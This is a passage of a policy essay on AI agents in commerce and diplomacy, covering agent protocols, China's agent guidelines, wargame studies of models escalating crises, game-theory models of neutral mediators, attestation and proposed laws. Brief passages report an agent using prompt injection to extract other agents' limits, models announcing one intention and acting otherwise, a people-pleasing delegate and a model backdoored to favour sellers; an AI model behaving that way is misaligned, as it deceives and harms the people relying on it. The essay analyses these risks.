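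The commerce protocols are still more closely tied to the companies that founded them. Early rules for the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) gave Google and Shopify four votes each on the technical council and had those eight voters elect four more, so the two companies together could win any majority vote. Bacudo (2026), in *Amazon, Meta & Microsoft join UCP technical council*, reports that the council had grown to ten organisations by late April, so Google and Shopify can probably no longer be sure of a majority. According to its project page, OpenAI and Stripe jointly control the Agentic Commerce Protocol and plan to move it to a neutral foundation later.

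### China's plan for agents

On 8 May 2026 China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued "Implementation Opinions" on AI agents. The agencies told officials and companies to promote national and industry standards for agent interoperability protocols (AIP). They also supported mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation.

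The most important proposal for control over agents is a set of registration platforms. These would manage agents' digital identities, help people and other agents find them, and hold information about each agent's capabilities, developer and compliance certificates. Under A2A, by contrast, a developer can publish an agent card without government permission.

A register could make fraud much easier to investigate. It would also give its operator all three of an intermediary's powers, since the operator could see who had built which agents, leave some out, and decide which appeared first in a search. The operator would have less power if agents could do business without registering. The Opinions only call for exploring the platforms and don't make registration compulsory.

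The document also says agents should comply with "mainstream societal values". China already has a similar rule for chatbots. Because agents also take actions, such a rule could affect which books an agent will order or which group's email it will send. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and may require testing and product recalls. Entertainment and office work would rely mostly on companies' own checks.

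Some of the provisions protect users from the agents' owners. Developers are supposed to sort decisions into those only the user can make, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent can make alone. The user keeps the right to know about the decisions the agent makes alone and to overrule them. A shopping agent that followed these provisions would have to tell its user more than AP2 requires.

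Beijing also wants less dependence on foreign technology. The Opinions encourage developers to make agents compatible with open-source chips, operating systems and AI models, and tell Chinese organisations to take an active part in writing international standards. Shortly before issuing the Opinions, China ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based maker of AI agents, according to Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026).

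The Opinions seem to be non-binding guidance. The text has no effective date or penalties, much of it tells officials to "explore" or "study" ideas, and both Caixin and the state news agency Xinhua, in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), call the document guidelines. At least one English-language account claims that the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026, but that date probably comes from China's separate rules on AI services that imitate human companions. The Opinions still matter because Chinese companies and local governments often act on such guidance before any law requires it, and binding standards may follow.

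### American standards and European payments

The US government has left companies to write most of the protocols. In February 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative also aims for the US to lead in international standards bodies, so both governments want to shape the rules that other countries will use. Washington can be less directive because American companies already wrote the leading protocols and hold every guaranteed seat on the Agentic AI Foundation's board.

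Europe's main concern is payments. Roughly two-thirds of card payments in the euro area run on international networks, chiefly Visa and Mastercard. In 2024, a group of European banks launched Wero, an alternative that moves money directly between bank accounts. The European Central Bank is also preparing a digital euro, which it has said it could issue in 2029 if the EU passed the necessary law in time.

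These projects could lose ground if people's agents pay only by card. AP2 allows any payment method, and its developers plan to support bank transfers, naming systems in India and Brazil as examples. But the initial version concentrated on cards. European banks therefore have a good reason to join the FIDO Alliance's payments group early, because adding Wero to a draft standard is easier than persuading thousands of shops to upgrade later.

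Export controls could also affect which agents people can use. If a government stopped its companies from deploying their models overseas but still let them serve foreigners through apps and programming interfaces, its AI services would stay available abroad in the form that is easiest to control. If relations then deteriorated, a foreign company that already ran one of the models on its own computers could keep using it, but one that sent each request to a server in the other country could lose access overnight, as users of Anthropic's newest models did in June 2026.

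### Do open protocols prevent capture?

Supporters think open protocols will prevent anyone from controlling the market for agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's chief technology officer wrote that the basic layer "should not become another toll road". A shop that has connected one agent through UCP can add another at little extra cost, and a company can replace its AI supplier without rebuilding its other software. If Google tried to change UCP to favour itself, other companies could copy the published version and continue without Google.

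That threat is credible only if shops and payment companies would switch to the copy. With email, by comparison, anyone can run a server and nobody charges for the format, but a small server's messages are not much use if Google's and Microsoft's spam filters reject them. The open format removed one way of controlling email and made the filters more important.

A shared protocol makes it possible for agents to connect to a service, but companies still decide which agents to accept. Amazon joined the council of UCP, a common language for shops and agents, in April 2026. In September it blocked Meta's agent, Muse, even though both companies were helping to write UCP. WeChat could probably accept A2A requests from Doubao as easily as from Huawei's assistant, but Tencent chooses which assistants to connect.

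The companies that write these protocols still have commercial incentives. PYMNTS's *The Protocol Power Struggle Reshaping AI-Driven Commerce* argued in late 2025 that Google's approach, in which shops supply structured product data, suits a company that earns its money from ads. ACP kept shops' existing checkouts, but at that time only Stripe fully supported its system for delegated payments. Both protocols were open, but each gave the companies behind it a head start in the part of the business they already dominated. PYMNTS also warned that even a slight bias could move a lot of sales when agents make millions of purchases.

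Open protocols seem worth having because they make it easier to leave an intermediary, but they protect dependent companies less than their supporters suggest. They don't help a developer if shops block its agent, or a shop if an agent never recommends it.

Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas propose to fill part of this gap with a right to use an agent. As Rinehart summarises it, the agent would have to work through the user's own browser and account, follow the user's directions, identify itself and collect no more data than the purchase requires. Rinehart objects that this would override private contracts, and that thousands of agents working at once impose a different burden from one human shopper. He would rather keep the market open to experiments than have governments choose a protocol or require access now.

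His worry about scale is reasonable, but shops could address it by limiting how many requests each customer's agent makes. Waiting would also let the largest shops and assistant providers keep setting the terms. A right that applied only to dominant shops would leave smaller ones free to experiment.

Control over how agents are identified may become the most valuable position in this competition. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues find that organisations have less control and depend more on shared frameworks and public infrastructure as their agents begin to deal with strangers. They list standards for identifying agents among what is still missing. Whoever sets those standards could protect shops from impostors and also decide whose agents are accepted as genuine.

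### Could the world's agents split into blocs?

Geopolitechs warns that AI could fragment, as some people fear the internet will, if American and Chinese systems become completely incompatible. This looks fairly unlikely at the level of formats. Huawei, Lenovo and Alibaba belong to the same foundation as Google and OpenAI, and A2A already runs on Chinese phones. The Opinions don't prohibit MCP or A2A. Even if China adopted a different protocol, software could translate between the two, and Rinehart expects agents to get good at doing this themselves.

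A split over recognition is more plausible. Passports follow an international format, so border officers can read one from almost any country, but each country still decides whom to admit. The same could happen with agents. A shop in Lyon might be able to read a Chinese agent's digital identity but have no reason to trust the registry that issued it. China might require a foreign agent to pass a test of its values before ordering from Taobao.

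This would cost exporters the most. A French shoe company selling in both markets might need two certified agents, two payment systems and two sets of records. Nike could afford these more easily than a small brand could. Consumers would notice it less, because most people buy from shops in their own country or through a local platform.

A Chinese registry for agents used in China would be mainly defensive, like Russia's payment network, and not necessarily destabilising. The danger would come from governments using recognition of each other's agents as leverage. If China made registration compulsory and then refused to register American agents, Washington could order American shops and card networks to reject Chinese agents, even if all the agents used the same protocol.

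## AI advisers in diplomacy and the risk of an unstable race

Wrongly trusting a foreign AI agent could do more harm in diplomacy than in retail. A foreign ministry might reveal the least it would accept in a treaty, or take bad advice about whether a rival is bluffing. Governments therefore have reason to want their own AI advisers, and perhaps to fear those their rivals build. Whether this leads to a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other, depends on how much governments come to rely on these advisers.

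### What governments do now

The documented uses of AI in diplomacy are fairly routine and resemble those in any large office. Since 2024, US State Department staff have used an internal chatbot, StateChat, to translate, summarise and draft documents. Mistakes can matter more in diplomacy, because a treaty's versions in different languages often have equal legal force, but officials can check a draft before they send it.

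Tools that model the other side or look for a deal have mostly been experiments. In 2018, IBM and the Brazilian branch of the International Chamber of Commerce demonstrated a program that answered trade negotiators' questions about rules of origin, which determine whether a product counts as made in a particular country. More recently, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used a program to look for terms on which Russia and Ukraine might stop fighting, after feeding it hundreds of peace treaties and news reports about each side's position.

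*Algorithmic Diplomacy and the Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that rich countries already use computer modelling in trade and climate talks to anticipate and neutralise poorer countries' positions. It cites two general books, one about AI and one about American economic power, and neither is a study of a negotiation. The claim may be partly true, since trade ministries have employed economists with computer models for decades, but it isn't evidence that AI advisers now shape the talks.

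The Belfer Center's *AI and Geopolitics*, which summarises a Harvard study group on crisis diplomacy, opens by asserting that states are adding AI to their diplomatic tools, but most of the rest consists of questions about the future. The group's guest, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, expected most military AI to help with work such as hiring and supply chains, not with combat or bargaining.

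There is better evidence that AI advises armed forces. The South China Morning Post reported in May 2026 that the US military had used AI more extensively against Iran than in any earlier war. One system, Palantir's Maven, combined data from many sources and recommended possible operations. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that Anthropic's Claude also supported the operations, even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government can therefore depend on a supplier it is in dispute with, even a domestic one.

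No government is publicly known to have let an AI agent conclude an international agreement. The public record probably understates what foreign ministries do with AI, however, because a ministry with a good model of its opponent's limits would keep quiet about it.

### Models in simulated crises

Real crises are rare and secret, so researchers have tested models in invented ones. In 2025 a CSIS team led by Benjamin Jensen compared seven models' recommendations in 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama model from Meta recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did, so a foreign ministry could apparently get more aggressive advice by changing supplier.

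The models also often suggested less forceful action when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain. Nobody is known to have intended this difference, which may come from the models' training text.

Each of those scenarios involved a single decision, so they couldn't show what happens when an opponent responds. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested this in early 2026 by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model could announce one intention and then do something else.

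In 95% of the games, at least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare, but no model gave in or withdrew, and threats led to escalation more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

The 95% figure doesn't predict how often a president advised by GPT-5.2 would start a nuclear war, because the games began in a crisis, offered nuclear weapons as an option and let the models make every decision. They also had no human players for comparison. An earlier experiment led by Max Lamparth at Stanford compared 214 national security experts with teams simulated by models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The people and the models broadly agreed on the overall approach but differed significantly in the actions they chose.

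For *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini react to each other's moves in several scenarios and then discuss the results. His trials suggested that AI agents may come to trade dozens of moves a day, and that even models that recognise the risk of escalation can be drawn towards conflict. He calls this evidence anecdotal, because he used only a few models and scenarios.

These experiments give good reason not to let current models manage a crisis alone. They are less informative about a minister who asks a model for advice and can ignore it, which is closer to how governments would probably use one at first. Several of the models tested are also out of date, and newer ones might behave better or worse.

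### How precautions could become a race

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that a security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and other states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI advisers seem likely to meet the second condition, because a program that finds traps in the other side's draft treaty can also help to write traps into its own side's drafts.

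Rivals may not agree on who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. They mainly discuss a race to build AI far more capable than people, but a foreign ministry would have the same difficulty judging a rival's negotiating system.

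Dependence on another country's model could also make states nervous. The supplier might read a ministry's questions or cut off its access in the middle of talks. Segal warns that technology companies could do the same to weaker states in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Most states have few alternatives because the United States and China have most of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters (about 75% and 15% in May 2025).

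A state that responds by building its own adviser doesn't make its supplier less safe, but denying a rival the means to build one is more provocative. On 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described America's lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

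Chinese commentators had already predicted in July that controls would tighten and push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times. If that happens, Washington will have less leverage over a more capable rival, which could make further restrictions look necessary. This is closer to a security dilemma than the disputes over shopping agents or WhatsApp are, although the two governments are competing over AI in general, not specifically over advisers.

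Fear of hidden influence could cause trouble even without manipulation. Google DeepMind's discussion facilitators shifted groups' charity donations without instructions to do so, and a government would struggle to prove that a similar effect in its own AI adviser was accidental. If British officials learned that a foreign model recommended more force to London than to Moscow, some would suspect sabotage. They might then reject a good compromise because that model had proposed it.

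A government could also attack a rival's adviser. One agent in the competition used prompt injection to make other agents reveal what they would accept, and a hostile government could try the same by hiding text in a draft agreement. The target might respond by keeping its adviser away from foreign documents, which would make the adviser less useful for negotiating.

Speed matters much more in a military crisis than in trade talks, where officials can usually take another week. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many of President Kennedy's advisers initially favoured air strikes, and he settled on a naval blockade only after several days of argument. If AI systems had been exchanging proposals and threats every few minutes, he might not have had that time. GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline suggests that speed could also make AI advice worse.

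AI advisers built on similar models can make the same mistakes. Suppose each side's adviser misreads the other side in 10% of exchanges. If the advisers' mistakes are unrelated, both misread the same exchange only 1% of the time. If the advisers are copies of one model, that figure could rise to nearly 10%, and neither would correct the other.

Some shared mistakes would be fairly harmless. If both advisers overestimate the same army, the two governments at least agree about who would win. It is much more dangerous if both advisers tend to conclude that the opponent is bluffing, because then neither government backs down.

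Governments could also feel pressure to give an AI adviser more authority because a rival has done so. If a rival's system sends 200 pages of new proposals every morning, a small delegation will need AI just to answer them. Rendall and colleagues think automated nuclear decisions could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system for automating a nuclear launch as a precedent.

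A government can lose control of its decisions to an AI adviser without formally delegating any authority to it. Mazarr describes "cognitive surrender", in which people let a model do their thinking for them, and imagines leaders who are afraid to interrupt an exchange they can no longer follow. An official who has ten minutes to approve a long AI analysis is still legally responsible for the decision, but probably exercises little judgment in making it.

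### A game for two states

A simple game shows when states would choose to share a mediator. Suppose an upstream country wants to store a river's water to generate electricity in winter, and a downstream country needs that water for its farms in summer. Each can tell a neutral AI mediator its real priorities and rely on the mediator's proposals, or conceal those priorities and use its own national system.

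The numbers below are each country's gain compared with having no agreement. The upstream country's gain comes first.

| | Downstream shares | Downstream uses its own system |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream shares** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Upstream uses its own system** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both countries share their priorities with the mediator, it finds the best trade, perhaps summer water in return for winter electricity, and each gains 4. If both use national systems, they agree on a cautious fixed quota worth 2 to each. If only one shares its priorities, the other learns its limits from the mediator's proposals and uses them to get a lopsided deal. The country that shared then gains nothing, and the other gains only 3 because the mediator can't find the best trade when one country hides its priorities.

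Each country has to guess what the other will do. Call the chance that the other shares *p*. The average gains are:

- from sharing: 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- from using a national system: 3 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Sharing is worth more only when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or when *p* is above two-thirds. At 60% confidence, sharing is worth 2.4 and the national system 2.6. At 70%, sharing is worth 2.8 and the national system 2.7. Both countries prefer that both share, but moderate distrust is enough to prevent it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each leave to chase a hare.

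If the stolen information is worth more, so that a lone defector gets 5, the national system is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*, so both countries defect and each gets 2 when it could have had 4. This version is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone can't fix it, because even a country that was certain the other would share would do better by cheating.

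An expected penalty of 2 for defecting alone lowers the payoff for doing so from 5 to 3 and restores the first game. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss, so a 50% chance of losing 4 would be enough. But sharing still requires two-thirds confidence that the other side will share. An expected penalty of 4 would reduce that to 40%, but governments would have to be able to detect cheating and be willing to punish it.

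A country can also act alone to make sharing safer. Suppose it keeps human negotiators who are good enough to reject the worst proposals, so that it gains 1 instead of 0 when the other country cheats. In the first game, sharing is then the better choice if the chance that the other country shares exceeds one-half. Keeping competent diplomats is an unusually attractive precaution because it threatens nobody.

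The game leaves out a lot. Real neighbours negotiate for decades, so a country that cheats this year may lose the other's trust in every later negotiation. That makes cooperation easier than in the game. But a country with a much better national system might gain more than 2 from using it, and so have less reason to share.

The numbers also depend on each government caring only about its own gain. A government that mainly wanted to stay ahead of its neighbour would prefer a result of 3 to 0 over 4 to 4, even in the first game. The game also requires a mediator that neither country controls. If a company from the upstream country ran it, that country's government might be able to read the downstream country's limits while appearing to cooperate.

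### Reasons not to be alarmed

Governments already avoid foreign AI for some sensitive work. Australia and Taiwan barred China's DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Horowitz says many countries in the Global South are building their own data centres and AI systems because they worry about depending on foreign ones.

Segal doubts that most countries can build a full set of AI technologies themselves. But instead of training a leading model itself, a foreign ministry can download an open-weight one and run it on its own computers, where the developer can't read the ministry's questions or cut off its access. The model might still have a slant from its training, so the ministry would need to test it, ideally by comparing it with models from other countries.

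People also still sign agreements. A treaty usually goes through lawyers and ministers, and often a parliament, who have weeks or months to find a bad clause. This review protects well against an adviser that makes obvious mistakes, but less well against one that gradually changes what officials want, since people who wrote with slanted assistants felt in control of their opinions. It also offers little protection in a crisis that lasts an hour.

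Better information could prevent some wars. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 how two rational states can fight even though war harms both. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. The first thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects to gain 60 from fighting. The second thinks its own chance is 60%, so it expects 50. No division of the territory gives both as much as they expect from war.

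If an AI system convinced both states that the first would win 60% of the time, they would expect only 50 and 30 from war. They could then settle on many peaceful divisions, such as 60 and 40. Rendall and colleagues accept that advanced AI might reduce misperception in this way, and that it could help monitor arms control agreements and let states make binding commitments. But both states have to believe the same estimate. If each relied on its own secret AI adviser, they could disagree as much as before and be more confident in their own estimates.

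The case against alarm seems strong for trade talks and ordinary diplomacy, because officials have time to check advice and a bad deal is rarely catastrophic. It is weaker for military crises, where governments have less time and already use AI to recommend operations.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China had reached one narrow understanding about military AI before 2026. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The agreement took a year of difficult diplomacy, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). Two months before the agreement, China had declined to sign a non-binding declaration with similar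 language at a summit in Seoul (Fortune, 2024). Beijing may have objected to other parts of that declaration, or preferred to deal with Washington directly.

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

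The two governments published nearly matching sentences about AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and China called it AI, although the White House had said that both sides agreed to use Trump's term. This difference is trivial, but they also left more important terms undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

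The channel could help with the problem of speed. If a Chinese AI system sent American officials a threat that no Chinese leader had approved, Beijing could use the channel to explain before Washington responded. Both sides would have to believe such explanations, however, and a government that had made a threat deliberately could falsely blame its AI system.

The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that China's official account had one line on AI, which called for more coordination and for keeping AI "always under human control". Xi had made the point about human control in September, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Trump told reporters that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", but didn't describe any.

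Bessent gave the most specific account in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". That description comes from one American official. China's line on AI is compatible with it but much vaguer, and doesn't mention military decisions.

Bessent's wording is also weaker than the 2024 statement on human control. The statement required human control over a decision, but Bessent spoke only of human involvement, a standard that an officer could meet by approving every recommendation within seconds. His account covers more than nuclear weapons, but he limited the ban on autonomous AI to "major" military actions without explaining which actions are major.

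Thorbecke calls this the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation, but even modest agreements between rivals can be useful. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea, without limiting how many either could build. Horowitz has proposed a similar agreement for autonomous weapons and vehicles, with rules for peacetime and procedures for calming an incident. Neither side would have to give up a technological lead, which may make such an agreement easier to reach than limits on AI itself.

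The sentences on AI that the two governments published in September don't mention AI advisers in diplomacy, and neither does China's line in November. They also don't address what happens if one country cuts off a model that another country's ministry uses, or if a supplier slants the model's advice. In the river game, regular talks might make each side more confident that the other will cooperate, but they add no penalty for cheating.

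Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could fairly quickly publish a joint text on human involvement and define what counts as an incident. Each side would find it much harder to verify that a person had really made the other's decision, because an officer's signature looks the same whether the officer spent an hour on the decision or only approved a model's recommendation.

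## Proposals for mediators that no party controls

The two countries in the river game would gain most by telling a neutral mediator what they really want, but the existence of such a mediator was an assumption of the game. Building one that rivals would trust is difficult. Researchers have proposed designs, secure hardware could support them, and lawmakers have drafted rules that would restrain an intermediary's owner. Most of this work concerns companies and consumers, for whom mistakes are less serious than they are for governments.

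### A delegate for each side and a mediator between them

One fairly detailed design comes from Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which a research group focused on the arrival of advanced AI published in 2026. Suppose a bakery wants to buy a year's supply of flour from a mill. The negotiation would work like this:

1. The baker tells her own AI delegate everything, including the highest price she would pay. The delegate reads her contracts and asks about anything unclear, such as whether she would accept fewer deliveries for a lower price. The miller briefs a different delegate.
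2. The delegates plan their strategies and communicate through a neutral mediator, which can also question the baker and the miller directly.
3. The mediator hears private information from both sides without passing it on, and looks for deals that both would like.
4. It sends a proposal to the delegates. Each takes it back to its principal and explains the trade-offs and how hard it would be to get more.
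5. The baker and the miller decide whether to accept.

A trusted company or institution would normally run the mediator. For higher-stakes negotiations, Forethought suggests cryptographic security and code that anyone can read.

Forethought thinks the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't possible today. Nobody knows how to make a delegate reliably pursue its principal's best interests, either. A delegate that has learned to please the baker might bring her a deal with a cheap first month because she will like it, even though a deal that costs more in the first month would save her money over the year. Forethought thinks current systems are good enough for many small matters and suggests starting with questions like where to set the office thermostat.

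Secrecy also makes collusion easier. Two mills could use a confidential mediator to agree on a minimum price for flour, leaving no emails for a competition authority to find. Forethought lists price-setting, crime rings and coup plots as possible abuses, though it expects some versions of the technology to do more good than harm. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) also predicts collusion between agents that negotiate copyright licences, and calls for institutions to supervise them. A mediator could keep sealed records that a court could open, but its users would then have to trust the court as well.

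### Why people would lie to an honest mediator

Even a perfectly secure mediator depends on what people tell it. Suppose somebody is selling a bicycle. She would accept either 60 or 95, and the buyer would pay either 65 or 100. Each figure is equally likely, and each person knows only their own. The table shows how much the two would gain in total from a sale:

| | Buyer would pay 100 | Buyer would pay 65 |
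|---|---|---|
| **Seller would accept 60** | 40 | 5 |
| **Seller would accept 95** | 5 | No worthwhile sale |

If every worthwhile sale happened, the average gain would be 12.5.

The mediator could set the price halfway between the buyer's reported maximum and the seller's reported minimum, but this can reward lying. For example, a buyer who would pay up to 100 may expect an honest seller whose minimum is equally likely to be 60 or 95. If the buyer is honest too, he pays 80 or 97.5 and gains 11.25 on average. If he claims a maximum of 65, he loses the sale half the time but otherwise pays only 62.5, which raises his average gain to 18.75. A seller whose minimum is 60 has the same reason to claim 95. If both lie, they miss a sale that would have gained them 40 in total.

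No other pricing rule solves this problem. A buyer whose real limit was 65 would refuse to pay more than that on average, so a buyer who would pay 100 could imitate him and gain at least 35 half the time, or 17.5 on average. The mediator has to let the second buyer gain at least that much by being honest, and the same is true of a seller who would accept 60. That buyer and that seller each turn up half the time, so the mediator has to leave each side an average gain of at least 8.75. The total of 17.5 is more than the 12.5 that the sales produce on average.

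The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general version of this result in 1983. When each side's limit could be anywhere within a range and the two ranges overlap, no rule can at once achieve every worthwhile sale, make honesty the best choice, leave both sides free to walk away and manage without outside money. With only a few possible limits, a rule that does all four sometimes exists. If the middle figures in the example were 70 and 90, the gains would be just large enough for such a rule to exist.

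The mediator could remove the reason to lie by arranging fewer sales. For example, it could arrange a sale only when the seller reports 60 and the buyer reports 100, at a price of 80. Neither would then gain by lying, but the average gain would be 10 instead of 12.5. However, a buyer and seller who were refused a sale but could still gain 5 from one might make their own deal. If they expected to do that, they might have a reason to lie again.

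Forethought accepts that lying will sometimes help, and hopes for a design in which it rarely helps, helps only a little, or is hard to do at the right moment. This aim seems reasonable, since people already bluff when they negotiate without a mediator.

### Proving which program is running

The baker might also worry that the mediator's operator will read her limit and sell it to the miller. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's operator can't normally look into. The chip computes a hash of the program, the same kind of short code that AP2 uses to detect changes to an order. It then signs the hash with a secret key that links the chip to its manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation.

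The baker's experts can read the mediator's published code, compute its hash and compare it with the attested hash. If they match, she encrypts her limit so that only the program in the sealed area can read it. If the operator had added a line that sent her limit to the miller, the hashes would differ. Attestation therefore mainly restricts observing, and also prevents the operator from secretly switching to a slanted version.

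A matching hash shows that the software is the same as the original version, but not that the original version was fair. The hash can cover the AI model as well as the code around it, but a model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. The developer might have trained the model to favour sellers, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears, which testers might never try. To rule this out, testers would need reliable records of the training data and of how the developer used it.

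The parties also have to trust the chip. In October 2025, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that somebody with physical access to a server could use equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD chips. Some of these were attestation keys, which an attacker could use to falsely certify that a program is running in a sealed area.

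Forethought suggests studying whether it is possible to prove exactly what code is running on a computer in the same room as both parties, where they could watch for tampering. But Chinese and American delegations might not trust each other's chips. They could run the mediator on both chips and compare the results, which would expose a chip that changed the answer. However, each chip would hold both sides' secrets, so the secrets could leak from either one.

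Secrets can also leak through the mediator's answers. Suppose the miller could keep changing his minimum price and asking whether a deal was possible. If the baker's limit was a whole number from 1 to 100, the miller could find it in about seven tries by halving the range each time. A mediator would therefore have to restrict how often people could revise their figures.

### When many mediators share one model

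Attestation could prove that a thousand mediators were running the same model, but if that model misjudged a certain kind of dispute, they would all misjudge it in the same way. Human mediators have biases too, but one may lean towards landlords and another towards tenants. Suppose a city used one model to settle 10,000 rent disputes worth €1,000 each, and the model gave landlords 2% too much. Each tenant would be unlikely to notice a loss of €20, but together tenants would lose €200,000.

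Using models from several developers would help if they made different mistakes, but they may not, since Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek all distorted British writers' opinions in similar directions. A shared model lets testers concentrate on one system, and a correction reaches everybody. It probably makes sense to use one well-tested model for small disputes, and to require several differently trained models to agree before they propose a settlement in a large one.

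### Mediating the choice of agents

A neutral mediator can't fully make up for badly chosen agents. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose intervening earlier, when each side chooses its agent's model, instructions and tools. They treat this choice as a game, because the best agent for one side often depends on what the other side chooses. They predict that the sides will reach a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices that neither side would want to change alone.

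In one of their examples, two players are bargaining over a contract. Each chooses an expensive model or a cheap one, and Player 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Expensive models help the players create more value. The tool does too, but it also gets Player 2 a larger share. Madmon and Tennenholtz chose the numbers for illustration. They show each player's gain after costs, with Player 1's first:

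| | Player 1: expensive model | Player 1: cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2: expensive model** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Player 2: cheap model** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Player 2: expensive model and tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Player 2: cheap model and tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Player 1 gains more with the cheap model whatever Player 2 does, and Player 2 always gains most with the cheap model and the tool. They therefore get 3.90 each, although both would have done better with expensive models and no tool.

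If the platform hosting the negotiation bans the tool, both players still choose cheap models, but their total gain rises to 8.47. Player 1's gain rises from 3.90 to 4.62, while Player 2's falls to 3.85. Player 1 could fully compensate Player 2 and still be much better off, but the ban doesn't require this. Madmon and Tennenholtz recognise that mediation can hurt some people and suggest that designers could require an outcome in which nobody loses.

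In an analysis of data from real bargaining between 13 models, restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models, excluding one outdated version, raised their combined gain by about 11%. If the outdated model had stayed available, both sides might have chosen it and done worse than with no restriction. A more flexible scheme recommended pairs of models and gave discounts to people who followed the recommendations. It raised the combined gain by about 30%, with discounts that cost about a tenth of the original gain.

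These results suggest that agent choice is worth studying, but the platform would gain a lot of power. It could steer every negotiation it hosted by deciding which tools to ban or which models to discount. Google would profit from a rule that allowed only Gemini, and everybody would then share Gemini's mistakes. A platform that mediates the choice of agents therefore needs independent oversight as much as one that mediates the negotiation itself.

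### Four rules for companies that provide agents

Laws could restrain the companies behind today's agents without waiting for better hardware. The main proposals limit different powers:

| Rule | Who could enforce it | Main cost | Power it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty to the user | A consumer regulator and the courts | Lost commissions and advertising income | Steering, and misuse of what the company observes |
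| Disclosure of payments and AI use | A consumer regulator | Users' time and attention | Steering, but only weakly |
| Auditable negotiation logs | A regulator and independent auditors | Secure storage and some loss of privacy | Steering, after it has happened |
| Right to choose and switch agents | A competition or consumer regulator | Building and protecting access for agents | Excluding |

In June 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic US senator, published a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), which combines provisions on loyalty, records and the right to choose an agent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, would enforce it. Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and it went to a Senate committee. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a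 member of the next Congress will have to reintroduce it.

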